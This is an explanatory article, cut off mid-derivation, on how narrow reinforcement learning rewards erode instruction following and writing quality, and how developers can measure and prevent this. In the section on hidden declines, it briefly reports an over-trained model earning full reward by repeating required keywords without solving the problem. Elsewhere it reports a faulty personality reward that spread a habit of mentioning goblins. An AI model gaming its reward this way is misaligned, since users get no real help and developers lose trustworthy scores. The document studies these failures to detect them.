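# How reinforcement learning on narrow goals harms instruction following and output quality, and how to detect and prevent it

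## What is trained, and what can be lost?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and writes by drawing one token at a time from those probabilities. Reinforcement learning scores the model's whole responses and adjusts the probabilities to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers use it on a large scale to improve models at mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. The same training can weaken abilities that the score doesn't measure, such as following the user's instructions and writing text that is easy to read.

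Developers might reward a model only for correct final answers to maths problems. A user then asks it how long a train needs to cover 240 km at 80 km/h, and wants the solution in under 100 words with no commas. The model correctly answers three hours, but it writes 350 words and uses commas. The check used in training would give this response full marks, although it meets only one of the user's three requirements. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MathIF, a test made of 420 prompts of this kind, and classes such responses as "correct but unfollowed". In the four models whose errors the paper breaks down, responses that were both correct and compliant were less common than responses that were only one or the other. That alone doesn't show that training caused the failures. To establish the cause, we would also need to know how the models behaved before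 training and what each stage of training changed.

### The stages of training

The first stage produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text. *RLHF Book*, an online textbook on the later stages, shows how further training changes the response to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note on calendar years, much as a web page might. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on that base model, answers in two sentences and stops.

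Post-training accounts for the difference, and it uses three sorts of material. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the material is prompts paired with example responses. Training raises the probability of each example, token by token, by minimising

$$-\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(y^{(i)} \mid x^{(i)}),$$

where $x^{(i)}$ is a prompt, $y^{(i)}$ its example response, and $\pi_\theta$ the policy, meaning the model seen as a probability distribution over responses. Preference training uses judgements of which of two responses is better. In one version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict those judgements and then scores new responses; another, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains on the pairs themselves. Either way the model learns from bad responses as well as good ones, which plain SFT doesn't offer.

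Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judge with an automatic check. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a version in which a response gets a reward of 1 if its answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For code, the check can be a set of test cases.

Each stage can improve some abilities and worsen others. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for its 405B model after every stage. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the model scored 63.4% after SFT, 59.9% after DPO and 67.3% after RLVR. DPO, the preference training stage, lowered the MATH score by 3.5 points but raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which compares its answers to ordinary requests with those of GPT-4 Turbo, from 30.4% to 49.8%.

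The order is not fixed either. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without SFT. For R1, it alternated SFT and reinforcement learning, running each twice. The starting model, against which losses are measured, is therefore whichever model went into the run under discussion, such as the base model for R1-Zero or the DPO model for the final RLVR stage of Tülu 3.

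### One step of reinforcement learning

DeepSeek trained both models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. A step begins with one question, to which the current model writes a group of $G$ responses. The check scores each response, giving rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each, which expresses how much better or worse it did than its group:

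$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose four responses to the train problem score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5. Every score is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Every token receives its response's advantage, so the update raises the probability of the tokens in the first and fourth responses and lowers the probability of those in the second and third. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability far from its old value in one update. The updated model then writes new responses, and the cycle repeats. The method is called on-policy because the model trains on its own current output. Guo and colleagues used 16 responses to each of 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million responses in total.

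Dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving more weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. If one response in sixteen is correct, its advantage is about 3.9. If all sixteen score the same, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing.

Suppose the user also asked for a short answer with no commas. The first of the four responses solves the problem in 60 words without a comma, and the fourth takes 400 words, with many commas and a paragraph in Chinese. Both get +1 because both answers are correct. The second response follows both constraints but makes an arithmetic error, so all its tokens get −1, including the ones that kept it short. An objective is narrow when many different behaviours earn the same reward, as the first and fourth responses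 do here. The reward for R1-Zero had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for placing the reasoning between designated tags. Responses that scored the same on both parts got the same reward, whatever their length, language or clarity.

Developers can make training goals less narrow. When Guo and colleagues trained R1, they added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language, so that a response half in Chinese no longer received as much reward as one wholly in English. Lambert and colleagues included both maths problems and prompts with checkable constraints in the RLVR stage of their 8B model. The model's score on IFEval, a general test of following such constraints, rose from 81.1% to 82.4%, while its average on six safety tests fell from 87.2% to 85.5%. Some of their other 8B runs scored even higher on IFEval and school maths but tended to score lower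 on other tests.

A behaviour that the reward leaves out does not necessarily get worse. In *DeepSeekMath*, a model trained with reinforcement learning on questions related to two English maths datasets also improved on Chinese maths tests, in one case from 84.6% to 88.8%. Those are still maths tests, so they do not measure whether the model keeps to word limits.

### Measuring how far a model has moved

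Researchers often express the total change in a model as a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

Let the outcomes be "the answer contains a comma" and "it doesn't". The starting model ($Q$) gives each a probability of 0.5; after training ($P$) the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. Then

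$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = 0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368.$$

If training had moved the first probability only to 0.6, the divergence would be 0.020, and with no movement it would be zero. The divergence also depends on the order of the distributions, so exchanging $P$ and $Q$ in the original example gives 0.511.

A model that changed in the opposite direction, using commas in only 10% of its answers, would also score 0.368. KL divergence measures how much a model has changed, not whether the change made it worse. This matters because GRPO, as first published, subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the objective to limit change.

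A real model has too many possible responses to sum over, so *DeepSeekMath* estimates the divergence from sampled tokens. For each token, it computes $\rho - \ln \rho - 1$, where $\rho$ is the reference model's probability for that token divided by the current model's. In the comma example, this gives 0.143 for the common outcome and 2.391 for the rare one. Weighted by 0.9 and 0.1, these values average to 0.368 again.

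### Two kinds of loss

Instruction following here means how fully a response meets the constraints in the prompt. Fu and colleagues sort these constraints into four types: length (fewer than 500 words), lexical (a required language or keyword), format (no commas, all lowercase, exactly three bullet points) and affix (a set phrase at the start or end). A short program can check each of them, so it is fairly easy to measure when a model gets worse at following them.

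Output quality is how well the text serves a human reader, and it is harder to define. The recurring faults are mixed languages, repetition, invented jargon, verbosity and overly dense prose. They can appear in the answer or in the reasoning trace, the text a reasoning model writes before its answer. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one trace. The forum post *The unintelligibility is ours* notes stray words such as "marinade" in the traces of several OpenAI models.

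Much of the evidence about answers comes from annoyed users. *Superhuman articulacy as an LLM safety target*, another forum post, collects examples from its author's work with coding agents, such as "3-submission backtest budget", which he couldn't understand even in context. The same agents would call a document "the report" and then "the deliverable" a line later. These complaints come from one person's logs, but they are useful for knowing what to look for. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) counts language features related to some of the same complaints. It finds that, relative to paraphrases of the same text, leading models overuse rare word sequences, verbs made from nouns, inanimate subjects and clauses that drop their "that" (as in "the file the script changed").

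### Failures that are not regressions

A regression is a measured fall in an ability that the starting model had. Fu and colleagues found one when they ran GRPO on maths problems with Qwen-2.5-7B, a base model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its maths accuracy rose from 13.6% to 28.4%, but the share of MathIF prompts on which it met every constraint fell from 15.95% to 10.48%, or from 67 prompts to 44. The model took the same test before and after one known training run, so there is little doubt that the training caused the loss, though the model rarely met every constraint to begin with. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case in which training a model that handles images on reasoning rewards alone lowered its performance on a perception task by 7%.

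R1-Zero satisfied 46.6% of prompts on IFEval, while the finished R1 satisfied 83.3%. This gap shows only that R1's additional training supplied something R1-Zero lacked. It doesn't show that narrow training damaged instruction following, because R1-Zero was trained from a base model that nobody had taught to follow instructions, and Guo and colleagues give no IFEval score for that base model alongside these figures. Reinforcement learning may have lowered the model's compliance, left it unchanged or even raised it.

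Comparisons between successive commercial models have a related weakness, because the models may differ in many ways at once. IT之家's *Anthropic工程师解释为何Claude写作变差* (2026), a Chinese news item, reports an explanation from Jackson Kernion, an Anthropic engineer who works on fine-tuning Claude models. He says their writing got worse after Opus 4.6 because later training put more weight on maths and code, and on technical explanations addressed to other AI models. He is well placed to know what the company trained for, but his explanation comes without a training run that changes only one factor.

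Sometimes a model picks up a bad habit from a faulty reward without losing any ability. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins in ChatGPT's metaphors to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, this reward scored responses that mentioned the creatures higher than responses to the same problem that didn't. The habit then spread to conversations where the personality was switched off. To a reader, this looks like any other fault in output quality, but the repair differs from that for a lost ability because the first thing to fix is the reward, which OpenAI removed.

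Finally, a model can break a constraint simply because it reasoned at length before answering. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) describes a prompt that asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to repeat the request and then write a hotel advertisement without commas. The model passed both checks when it answered directly, but the paper lists the prompt among those where reasoning made compliance worse. The model's parameters were the same in both conditions, so it had not lost the ability to comply. Fu and colleagues deliberately produced the effect by appending the word "Wait" whenever a small reasoning model was about to stop thinking. As they raised the number of forced continuations from two to eight, the model met fewer of its constraints, even though it received no further training.

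This cause is hard to distinguish from a true regression because reinforcement learning often lengthens the reasoning. R1-Zero's responses, for example, grew steadily throughout its training. If compliance drops after such a run, the model may have become worse at obeying constraints, or it may obey them as well as before at any given length but write longer traces. Comparing the model before and after training on traces of equal length would help distinguish these explanations.

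## How can developers tell that a model has got worse?

Developers need tests other than the training reward to compare a model before and after training. Suppose a model is given maths problems with a word limit, and the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of length. If the model solves 70% of the problems both before and after training, but starts exceeding the word limit every time when it previously never did, its average reward stays at 0.7. If its accuracy instead rises to 75% while it stops keeping to the limit, the average reward goes up.

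The other measures that developers usually watch can also fail to show the decline. In *TMS*, Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used SFT to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH, and tested checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). They also tested each checkpoint on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions not used in the training.

| Training step | ARC-Challenge | MATH | Loss on held-out maths problems | Training loss |
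|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.9% | 48.1% | 1.88 | 1.85 |
| 500 | 59.1% | 52.5% | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 52.3% | 56.5% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| 2,000 | 49.5% | 61.2% | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| 5,000 | 45.2% | 62.4% | 0.98 | 0.04 |

Khan and colleagues treat the rise in held-out loss after step 1,000 as a warning sign. By then, the model's ARC-Challenge score had already fallen by 14.6 points, two-thirds of its eventual drop, while every maths measure was still improving.

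Reinforcement learning can hide a decline in the same way as this supervised training. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, used GRPO to reward an 8B Tülu 3 model for meeting constraints that a program can check. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1% to 92.2%, but its AlpacaEval 2 win rate on ordinary requests fell from 33.5% to 21.3%. They also show an over-trained model responding to a problem about a flower shop's profits by repeating the required keywords in bold. The prompt required certain words, highlighted text and at least 972 words, so a response like this can earn full reward without addressing the problem.

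### What to test besides the target task

Developers therefore need retention tests, which measure abilities that the training doesn't target and should preserve. Tests of knowledge and reasoning are the obvious candidates, but users also rely on a model's habits. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, sort abilities into three groups:

- CAN is what a model can do when prompted well, such as recalling facts, solving problems and working in several languages.
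- WILL is what it does by default: whether it answers or refuses, how much ground it covers, and how long and how heavily formatted its answers are.
- HOW is how reliably it carries out instructions, including constraints, output formats, tool use, citations and commitments made earlier in a conversation.

Their suite draws about 19,300 items from 28 existing benchmarks. They report each result as a percentage change from the starting model's score, so a fall from 80% to 72% counts as −10%.

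Thede and colleagues further trained seven instruct models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on mixtures containing legal or medical data. They used SFT, DPO, or SFT followed by DPO. A test suite has to be broad because a model can improve on some tests while getting much worse on others. After training on legal data, the 80B Qwen model gained 0.4% on a knowledge test and 0.7% on IFEval but lost 16.4% on multilingual tests.

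Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did the most damage. In the legal runs it lowered instruction following by 13.5% in the Llama models and by 2% to 3% in the others. Direct preference optimization (DPO) afterwards brought the Llama models back to within 1.7% of where they started. The two methods normally use different data, so Thede and colleagues also compared them using the same amount of data, mix of subjects and training settings. Instruction following fell by an average of 12.7% with SFT and 2.7% with DPO, so the data alone are unlikely to explain the difference.

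The only GRPO experiment was preliminary and used three models and legal data. The average fall was about 4%, similar to DPO's, but the Llama model lost noticeably more in instruction following and output format. The reward came from a learned reward model, so this result may not apply to RLVR on maths or code.

Some of what CapTrack scores as forgetting might be welcome. SFT on legal data lowered the verbosity measure by 39.3% in the Gemma models and 35.8% in the Llama models, and many users would prefer shorter answers. One of the largest falls, 54.9% in Gemma, was on a measure that uses prompts from which the researchers had removed the question. It scores an attempt to respond as good and a refusal as bad, but declining to guess at a missing question may be better. Thede and colleagues accept that whether a change in default behaviour is harmful depends on what the model is used for.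 Developers should decide which direction of change counts as worse before they look at the results.

A retention test is also only useful if the starting model passes a fair share of it. The Qwen base model that Fu and colleagues trained rarely passed a MathIF prompt even before training, so its score had little room to fall. One strength of MathIF is that it attaches constraints to the target task itself. A model might still obey a word limit in an email after it has stopped doing so in a maths solution, so a test suite needs both kinds of prompt.

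### Constraints that a program can check

IFEval is the most popular test of this kind. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced its 541 prompts, which use 25 types of constraint, such as a minimum word count, a forbidden keyword or output in JSON (a structured data format). Most prompts have one to three constraints.

Even simple checks are sometimes wrong. If a user wants an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that line in bold, an exact match will fail because of the asterisks that mark the bold text. Zhou and colleagues therefore score each response in two ways. For the strict score, they check the response as it stands. For the loose score, they also check versions with the asterisks, the first line and the last line removed, in every combination, and accept the response if any version passes. The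 loose score can pass responses that break the instruction, since deleting a line may bring an overlong answer under its limit.

Comparing both scores before and after training is more informative than comparing either one alone. If only the strict score falls, the model may just have started opening its answers with "Sure, here it is:". If both fall, the cause is probably something else.

A short program can't check many real constraints. *FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) includes requests such as answering in the style of Shakespeare with a touch of humour. Its 820 instructions come in levels, each adding one constraint, up to five. The levels show where a model starts to fail, and GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 met about three constraints in a row on average. Nearly half of the instructions are open-ended, so a program can't score the responses and GPT-4 judges them instead. Its prompt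 shows how the instruction was built up, and it answers yes or no for each constraint.

Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench because they suspected that models had learned to follow IFEval's 25 types of instruction and few others. IFBench has 300 prompts and 58 new types of instruction, such as writing twice as many statements as questions. Before they trained it further, the Tülu 3 model scored 81.1% on IFEval but only 25.5% on IFBench.

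Part of the gap between IFEval and IFBench scores reflects difficulty, since IFBench's constraints were deliberately chosen to be hard. The training experiments are better evidence of overfitting. Adding more of IFEval's constraint types to the training data helped on IFEval but made less difference on IFBench. In another experiment, only the numbers in the constraints differed between training and testing. For instance, a model was trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20. It scored consistently lower than a model trained on the same range as the test.

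If the training data contain the constraint types in IFEval, a model's IFEval score can stay high while the model gets worse at every other kind of constraint. Developers who use IFEval to check that a model still follows instructions can guard against this by keeping some constraint types out of all training data and testing on those.

Scores near the ceiling are another problem. In June 2026, LLM Stats listed an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, at 95.0% on IFEval. Scores on IFBench are rising too. Leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% when it came out, and Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* now lists a top score of 83.3%, for Grok 4.3. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a general pattern in which models take only months to saturate tests meant to last for years.

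A saturated test can still detect a collapse, since the score has room to fall. It is poor at detecting a slight decline, because the model passes most of the prompts so easily that it would have to get much worse before failing them. Prompts with four or five constraints make slight declines easier to detect.

Finally, a constraint check misses any problem it wasn't written to detect, as the flower shop response shows. The evaluation in *Jais 2* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-centred models, addresses this by giving zero to any response that is incoherent, very repetitive or in the wrong language, whatever constraints it meets. The resulting score mixes unmet constraints with these other failures, so it is better to report the two separately as well.

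### Hard and soft accuracy

Developers can score a response to a prompt with several constraints in two ways. Hard accuracy is 1 if the response meets every constraint and 0 otherwise, while soft accuracy is the fraction of constraints it meets. Suppose the train problem from earlier must be answered in fewer than 100 words, with no commas, and with "hours" as the last word. A response that meets the first two constraints but not the third has a hard accuracy of 0 and a soft accuracy of 2/3.

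For $m$ prompts with $n$ constraints each, let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if the response to prompt $i$ meets constraint $j$ and 0 otherwise. Jiang and colleagues, who call these measures satisfaction rates, define them as

$$\text{hard} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{n} s_{ij}, \qquad \text{soft} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_{ij}.$$

The product is 1 only if every $s_{ij}$ for that prompt is 1. IFEval can also be scored by individual constraint or by whole prompt. In 2023, GPT-4 met 83.6% of the individual constraints but met every constraint in only 76.9% of the prompts.

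Hard accuracy is more sensitive to a general decline. If a model meets each of three constraints 90% of the time, independently, it meets all three 72.9% of the time. If the 90% falls to 80%, hard accuracy falls by almost 22 points, to 51.2%.

Soft and hard accuracy can move in opposite directions. For example, a model might be tested on ten prompts with three constraints each. Before training, it meets all three constraints on six prompts and none on the other four, so both measures are 60%. After training, it meets exactly two on every prompt, so soft accuracy rises to 66.7% and hard accuracy falls to zero. The model now fails any user who needs all three constraints met, but the soft score shows that it still follows some instructions.

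### Adding up losses across tests

A suite produces many scores, and a plain average lets a gain on one test conceal a loss on another. Khan and colleagues avoid this with a forgetting score that ignores gains:

$$\mathcal{F} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{T}} \min(\Delta_b, 0),$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of retention tests and $\Delta_b$ is the change on test $b$. Zero means that no test went down.

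This score counts random noise as forgetting. Suppose five tests change by +2, −2, +1, −1 and 0 points by chance. The average change is zero, but the forgetting score is (−2 − 1)/5 = −0.6. If the model hasn't changed and the differences follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected score is $-\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about −0.4$\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is 2 points, a model that has lost nothing would score about −0.8 on average.

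Using more prompts per test reduces the noise, $\sigma$, but adding more tests doesn't help because each brings its own noise. Developers can also get a baseline by running the starting model twice and computing the forgetting score between the two runs. A trained model's score means little unless it is clearly worse than this baseline.

Gains on some questions can hide losses on others within a single test. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, point out that knowing one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. They count the questions that go from right to wrong separately from those that go from wrong to right. Some of these changes can be due to chance. If two models guessed at random on yes-or-no questions, 25% of the questions would go from right to wrong and look like forgetting.

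To correct for guessing on questions with $k$ options, they subtract the share of losses that luck would produce,

$$\frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}}),$$

where $a$ is accuracy. For four options and a fall from 80% to 70%, this comes to (0.2/3) × 0.3, or 2% of the questions. The formula assumes that a model which doesn't know an answer picks evenly among the options, which is only roughly true.

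A model can score lower on a test without having lost the ability being tested. Harmon and colleagues noticed that models specialised for code sometimes answered a factual question and then kept writing code, and the answer, often buried in that code, was hard to extract. Putting a few examples in the prompt reduced the problem. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls such recoverable losses "spurious forgetting". Developers can check for it by rerunning a failed test with examples in the prompt. If the score recovers, the problem will probably be easier to fix, though users have still lost something because most won't supply examples.

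### Telling a loss from noise

Suppose a model passes 200 of 420 prompts before training. Afterwards it fails 30 of those 200 and passes 12 that it used to fail, so it now passes 182.

| | Passes after | Fails after |
|---|---|---|
| **Passed before** | 170 | 30 |
| **Failed before** | 12 | 208 |

The pass rate has gone from 47.6% to 43.3%. If the two totals came from separate sets of prompts, the usual test would divide the difference by its standard error:

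$$z = \frac{0.476 - 0.433}{\sqrt{0.455 \times 0.545 \times \tfrac{2}{420}}} \approx 1.25.$$

A difference at least this large, in either direction, would occur by chance about 21% of the time, so a developer might well dismiss it.

But both models answered the same prompts, and that makes the comparison much more precise. Some prompts are easy and some are hard, and this variation affects both totals equally. McNemar's test removes it by using only the prompts whose result changed:

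$$\frac{(30-12)^2}{30+12} = \frac{324}{42} \approx 7.7.$$

If losses and gains were equally likely, a value at least this high would occur about 0.55% of the time (p ≈ 0.0055). The same data that looked like noise are therefore fairly strong evidence of a loss.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend an exact version of the test that checks only whether the model has got worse. It treats the 42 changed prompts as coin tosses and computes the probability of 30 or more heads, which is about 0.004. They studied compressed models, which should behave like the originals, but the statistics apply equally to trained ones. In one case, they found that a compressed Llama model's accuracy across several datasets had fallen by only 0.79%, with a p-value of about 0.00002.

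They also explain why some results change even when the model hasn't. At temperature zero, a model always takes its most probable token, but rounding errors in the hardware can still change which token that is, and this affects the rest of the response. For reasoning models, they cite accuracy differences of up to 9% from this cause alone. Developers can therefore expect a few results to change, but losses that clearly outnumber gains are evidence that the model has got worse.

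Detecting a small loss takes many prompts. If 10% of results change, as in the example, a one-sided test at the 5% level with 420 prompts will detect a true fall of 3.8 points about 80% of the time, according to the formula from Kübler and colleagues. Detecting a fall of 1 point as reliably would take around 6,200 prompts.

Running many tests makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%, if the model is unchanged. A common correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to 0.25%. The result in the example above, at 0.55%, would then no longer count as significant. Developers can avoid much of this problem by choosing one main test in advance, or by repeating any alarming result on new prompts.

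The test compares two particular models, so it doesn't show that the training method made the model worse. Developers would need several runs to show that, because a second run of the same method with a different random seed might have turned out better.

### Measuring the quality of text

Some writing faults are easy to count. For example, a language identifier, a small program that labels passages by language, can detect when a model drifts from English into Chinese, though it is less reliable on short fragments, names and formulas. The share of responses containing any foreign passage is usually a more useful measure than the average share of foreign words, which barely changes when one long answer in fifty contains a paragraph of Chinese.

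A simple measure of repetition is the share of four-word sequences that have already appeared in the response. The flower shop response cycled through "call implement physical shoulder interview interview". A hundred rounds of that would contain 597 four-word sequences, only six of them distinct, so the repetition rate would be 99%. Ordinary prose scores far lower, though tables and code can be legitimately repetitive.

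Strange wording is harder to count, and here perplexity can help. It measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If a fixed model $q$ assigns probabilities to the $T$ tokens of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right).$$

If every token had a probability of 0.25, the perplexity would be 4, and at 0.05 it would be 20. The starting model is a natural choice for $q$, because a rise in perplexity then means that the trained model is writing text to which the starting model assigns a lower probability. That text may be garbled, or it may contain correct solutions that the starting model couldn't produce. Bad text can also have low perplexity. Once text starts repeating, each word is easy to predict, so repetitive nonsense may score better than good prose, and perplexity should therefore never be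 the only measure.

These counts can't measure whether a reader understands the answer, so developers also use judges, either people or other models. People are slow and expensive and disagree with each other, while model judges are cheap but have their own faults. Both tend to favour long, confident and neatly formatted answers.

CapTrack's medical results show how hard it can be to tell a real drop in quality from a judge's bias towards longer answers. A model judge compared each trained model's answers to medical questions with those of its starting model. After SFT, the Qwen models won between 30% and 42% of these comparisons, the two Gemma models won about 14%, and the smaller Llama model won 9%. In the legal runs, SFT shortened answers most in the Gemma and Llama families. Perhaps the short answers left out things that patients need to know, or perhaps the judge favoured longer answers.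 Developers could find out by comparing answers of similar length, or by asking doctors which omissions mattered.

A judge's ratings also depend on the prompt it is given. Pyatkin and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to rate responses from before and after their constraint training, but removed the constraints from the prompts it saw. The earlier model got higher ratings. This fits the fall in AlpacaEval 2 scores, but even a perfect model would show some of this drop. If a user wants each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet, an answer that does this will look odd to a judge that hasn't seen the request.

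Unlike the medical comparison, CapTrack's retention tests split the judge's work into small decisions, such as whether the source supports one particular claim, so the judge's taste has less influence on the score. The judge doesn't know which model wrote the answer, and a fixed formula combines its decisions. When Thede and colleagues repeated the scoring with other judges, the measured changes typically varied by only 1.1 percentage points. This suggests that the results depend little on the choice of judge, though judges that share a bias will also agree with each other.

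A comprehension test may be better than a rating for detecting dense or jargon-filled writing. The reader sees only the answer and has to explain what it means or what to do next. If the reader likes the answer but can't explain it, the answer has a fault that a preference score would miss.

### Watching a training run

All of these measurements are more useful during training than after it, when the only choices left are to repair the model or to start again. A workable procedure looks like this:

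1. Before training, fix the prompts, the sampling settings and the maximum response length. Run the starting model several times on every prompt to see how much its scores vary on their own.
2. At each checkpoint, run a small set of a few hundred prompts: ordinary requests, constraints on ordinary requests, and constraints on the target task. Add the cheap counts of language, repetition and length. Run the full suite less often.
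3. Draw several responses to each prompt and compare pass rates prompt by prompt. If a prompt passes three times out of four before training and once afterwards, its change is −0.5. Average these changes over the prompts and use their spread to estimate the error. Four responses to 420 prompts aren't 1,680 independent results.
4. Write down a stopping rule in advance, such as pausing if hard accuracy falls by more than 3 points and a second set of prompts confirms the fall. Then return to the last checkpoint that passed.
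5. Keep one set of prompts for the end. A checkpoint chosen because it did well on the monitoring prompts will look slightly better on them than it really is.

Response length is especially worth tracking because it is easy to record and often changes early. von Csefalvay (2025), in *The post-training instrument cluster*, suggests investigating if the mean length moves by more than 30% from the starting model's, or its variance by more than 50%. He also treats it as a warning when over 20% of responses hit the maximum length. These are a practitioner's rules of thumb, and training for reasoning may well exceed them without doing harm. But cut-off responses distort other tests. For example, a cut-off response can't end with the phrase the user asked for, so the model can appear to have lost the ability to follow that instruction. The KL divergence from the starting model is also worth logging,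 and a sudden jump is a good reason to run the full test suite early.

The hardest part is choosing how much loss to accept. In the run that Khan and colleagues describe, a limit of 5 points lost on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, would have stopped training at step 500. By then the model had gained 4.4 points on MATH and lost 7.8 on ARC-Challenge. The run had no limit and went on to step 5,000. In the last 3,000 steps, the model gained 1.2 points on MATH and lost another 4.3 on ARC-Challenge.

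## Why does a reward change behaviour it does not mention?

A reward for correct maths answers can change how a model writes, even though the reward doesn't depend on the writing. If garbled answers happen to be right more often than clean ones, rewarding correctness makes garbled text more common. Training on maths also changes the model's weights, the adjustable numbers it uses for every task. And if clean and garbled answers earn the same reward, nothing in the training corrects a drift towards garbled text.

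### Selection of correlated traits

The easiest policy to analyse is a table that lists every possible response to a prompt with its probability. Suppose an update multiplies each probability by the exponential of the response's reward, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$p_\beta(y)=\frac{p(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{\sum_{y'}p(y')\,e^{\beta r(y')}}.$$

Here $r(y)$ is the reward for response $y$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the update. Let $s(y)$ be 1 if the response has some trait, such as clean text, and 0 if it doesn't. The trait's rate is then $T(\beta)=\sum_y p_\beta(y)\,s(y)$, and differentiating it gives

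$$\frac{dT}{d\beta}=\mathbb{E}_\beta[s\,r]-\mathbb{E}_\beta[s]\,\mathbb{E}_\beta[r]=\operatorname{Cov}_\beta(s,r).$$

The second term comes from the rescaling. At $\beta=0$, the rate therefore changes in proportion to the trait's covariance with reward in the starting model. A trait becomes more common if responses that have it earn more on average than responses that don't, whatever the reason.

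Suppose the starting model's responses to a maths problem have these probabilities:

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean text** | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| **Garbled text** | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The text is clean 90% of the time, and the answer is correct 52% of the time. Clean answers are right half the time but garbled ones are right 70% of the time, so the covariance of clean text with correctness is negative: 0.45 − 0.90 × 0.52 = −0.018. An update of strength 1 multiplies the probability of each correct response by $e$, or about 2.718. After rescaling, the rate of clean text is

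$$\frac{0.45e+0.45}{0.52e+0.48}\approx 0.884.$$

Accuracy has risen from 52% to 74.7%, and clean text has fallen from 90% to 88.4%. Further updates have less and less effect, because the reward hardly varies once nearly every response is correct. The rate of clean text approaches 0.45/0.52, or 86.5%, which is the share of initially correct responses that were clean.

That is a modest loss, but selection can do more damage on hard problems. If clean answers were right 1% of the time and garbled answers 10% of the time, garbled answers would rise from 10% to 53% of responses in the limit.

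Only comparisons between responses to the same prompt show which traits training will reinforce, because training changes how the model responds to each prompt but not how often the prompt comes up. Pooling responses across prompts can reverse the result. Suppose the model answers an easy problem and a hard one equally often. On the easy problem, 5% of responses are garbled, and 90% of the clean responses and all of the garbled ones are right. On the hard problem, half the responses are garbled, and 10% of the clean responses and 20% of the garbled ones are right. Across both problems, 62% of clean responses are right but only 27% of garbled ones, so garbling looks like a sign of failure. Yet garbled responses do better on each problem, so training would make them more common on both.

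In a neural network, an update doesn't treat each response separately, so the reward alone no longer determines how far each probability moves. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, start from the movement itself. They divide each response's probability after a training step by its probability before, and call this ratio $\omega$. Because $\omega$ averages 1 over the old policy,

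$$\Delta T=\mathbb{E}[\omega s]-\mathbb{E}[s]=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,s),$$

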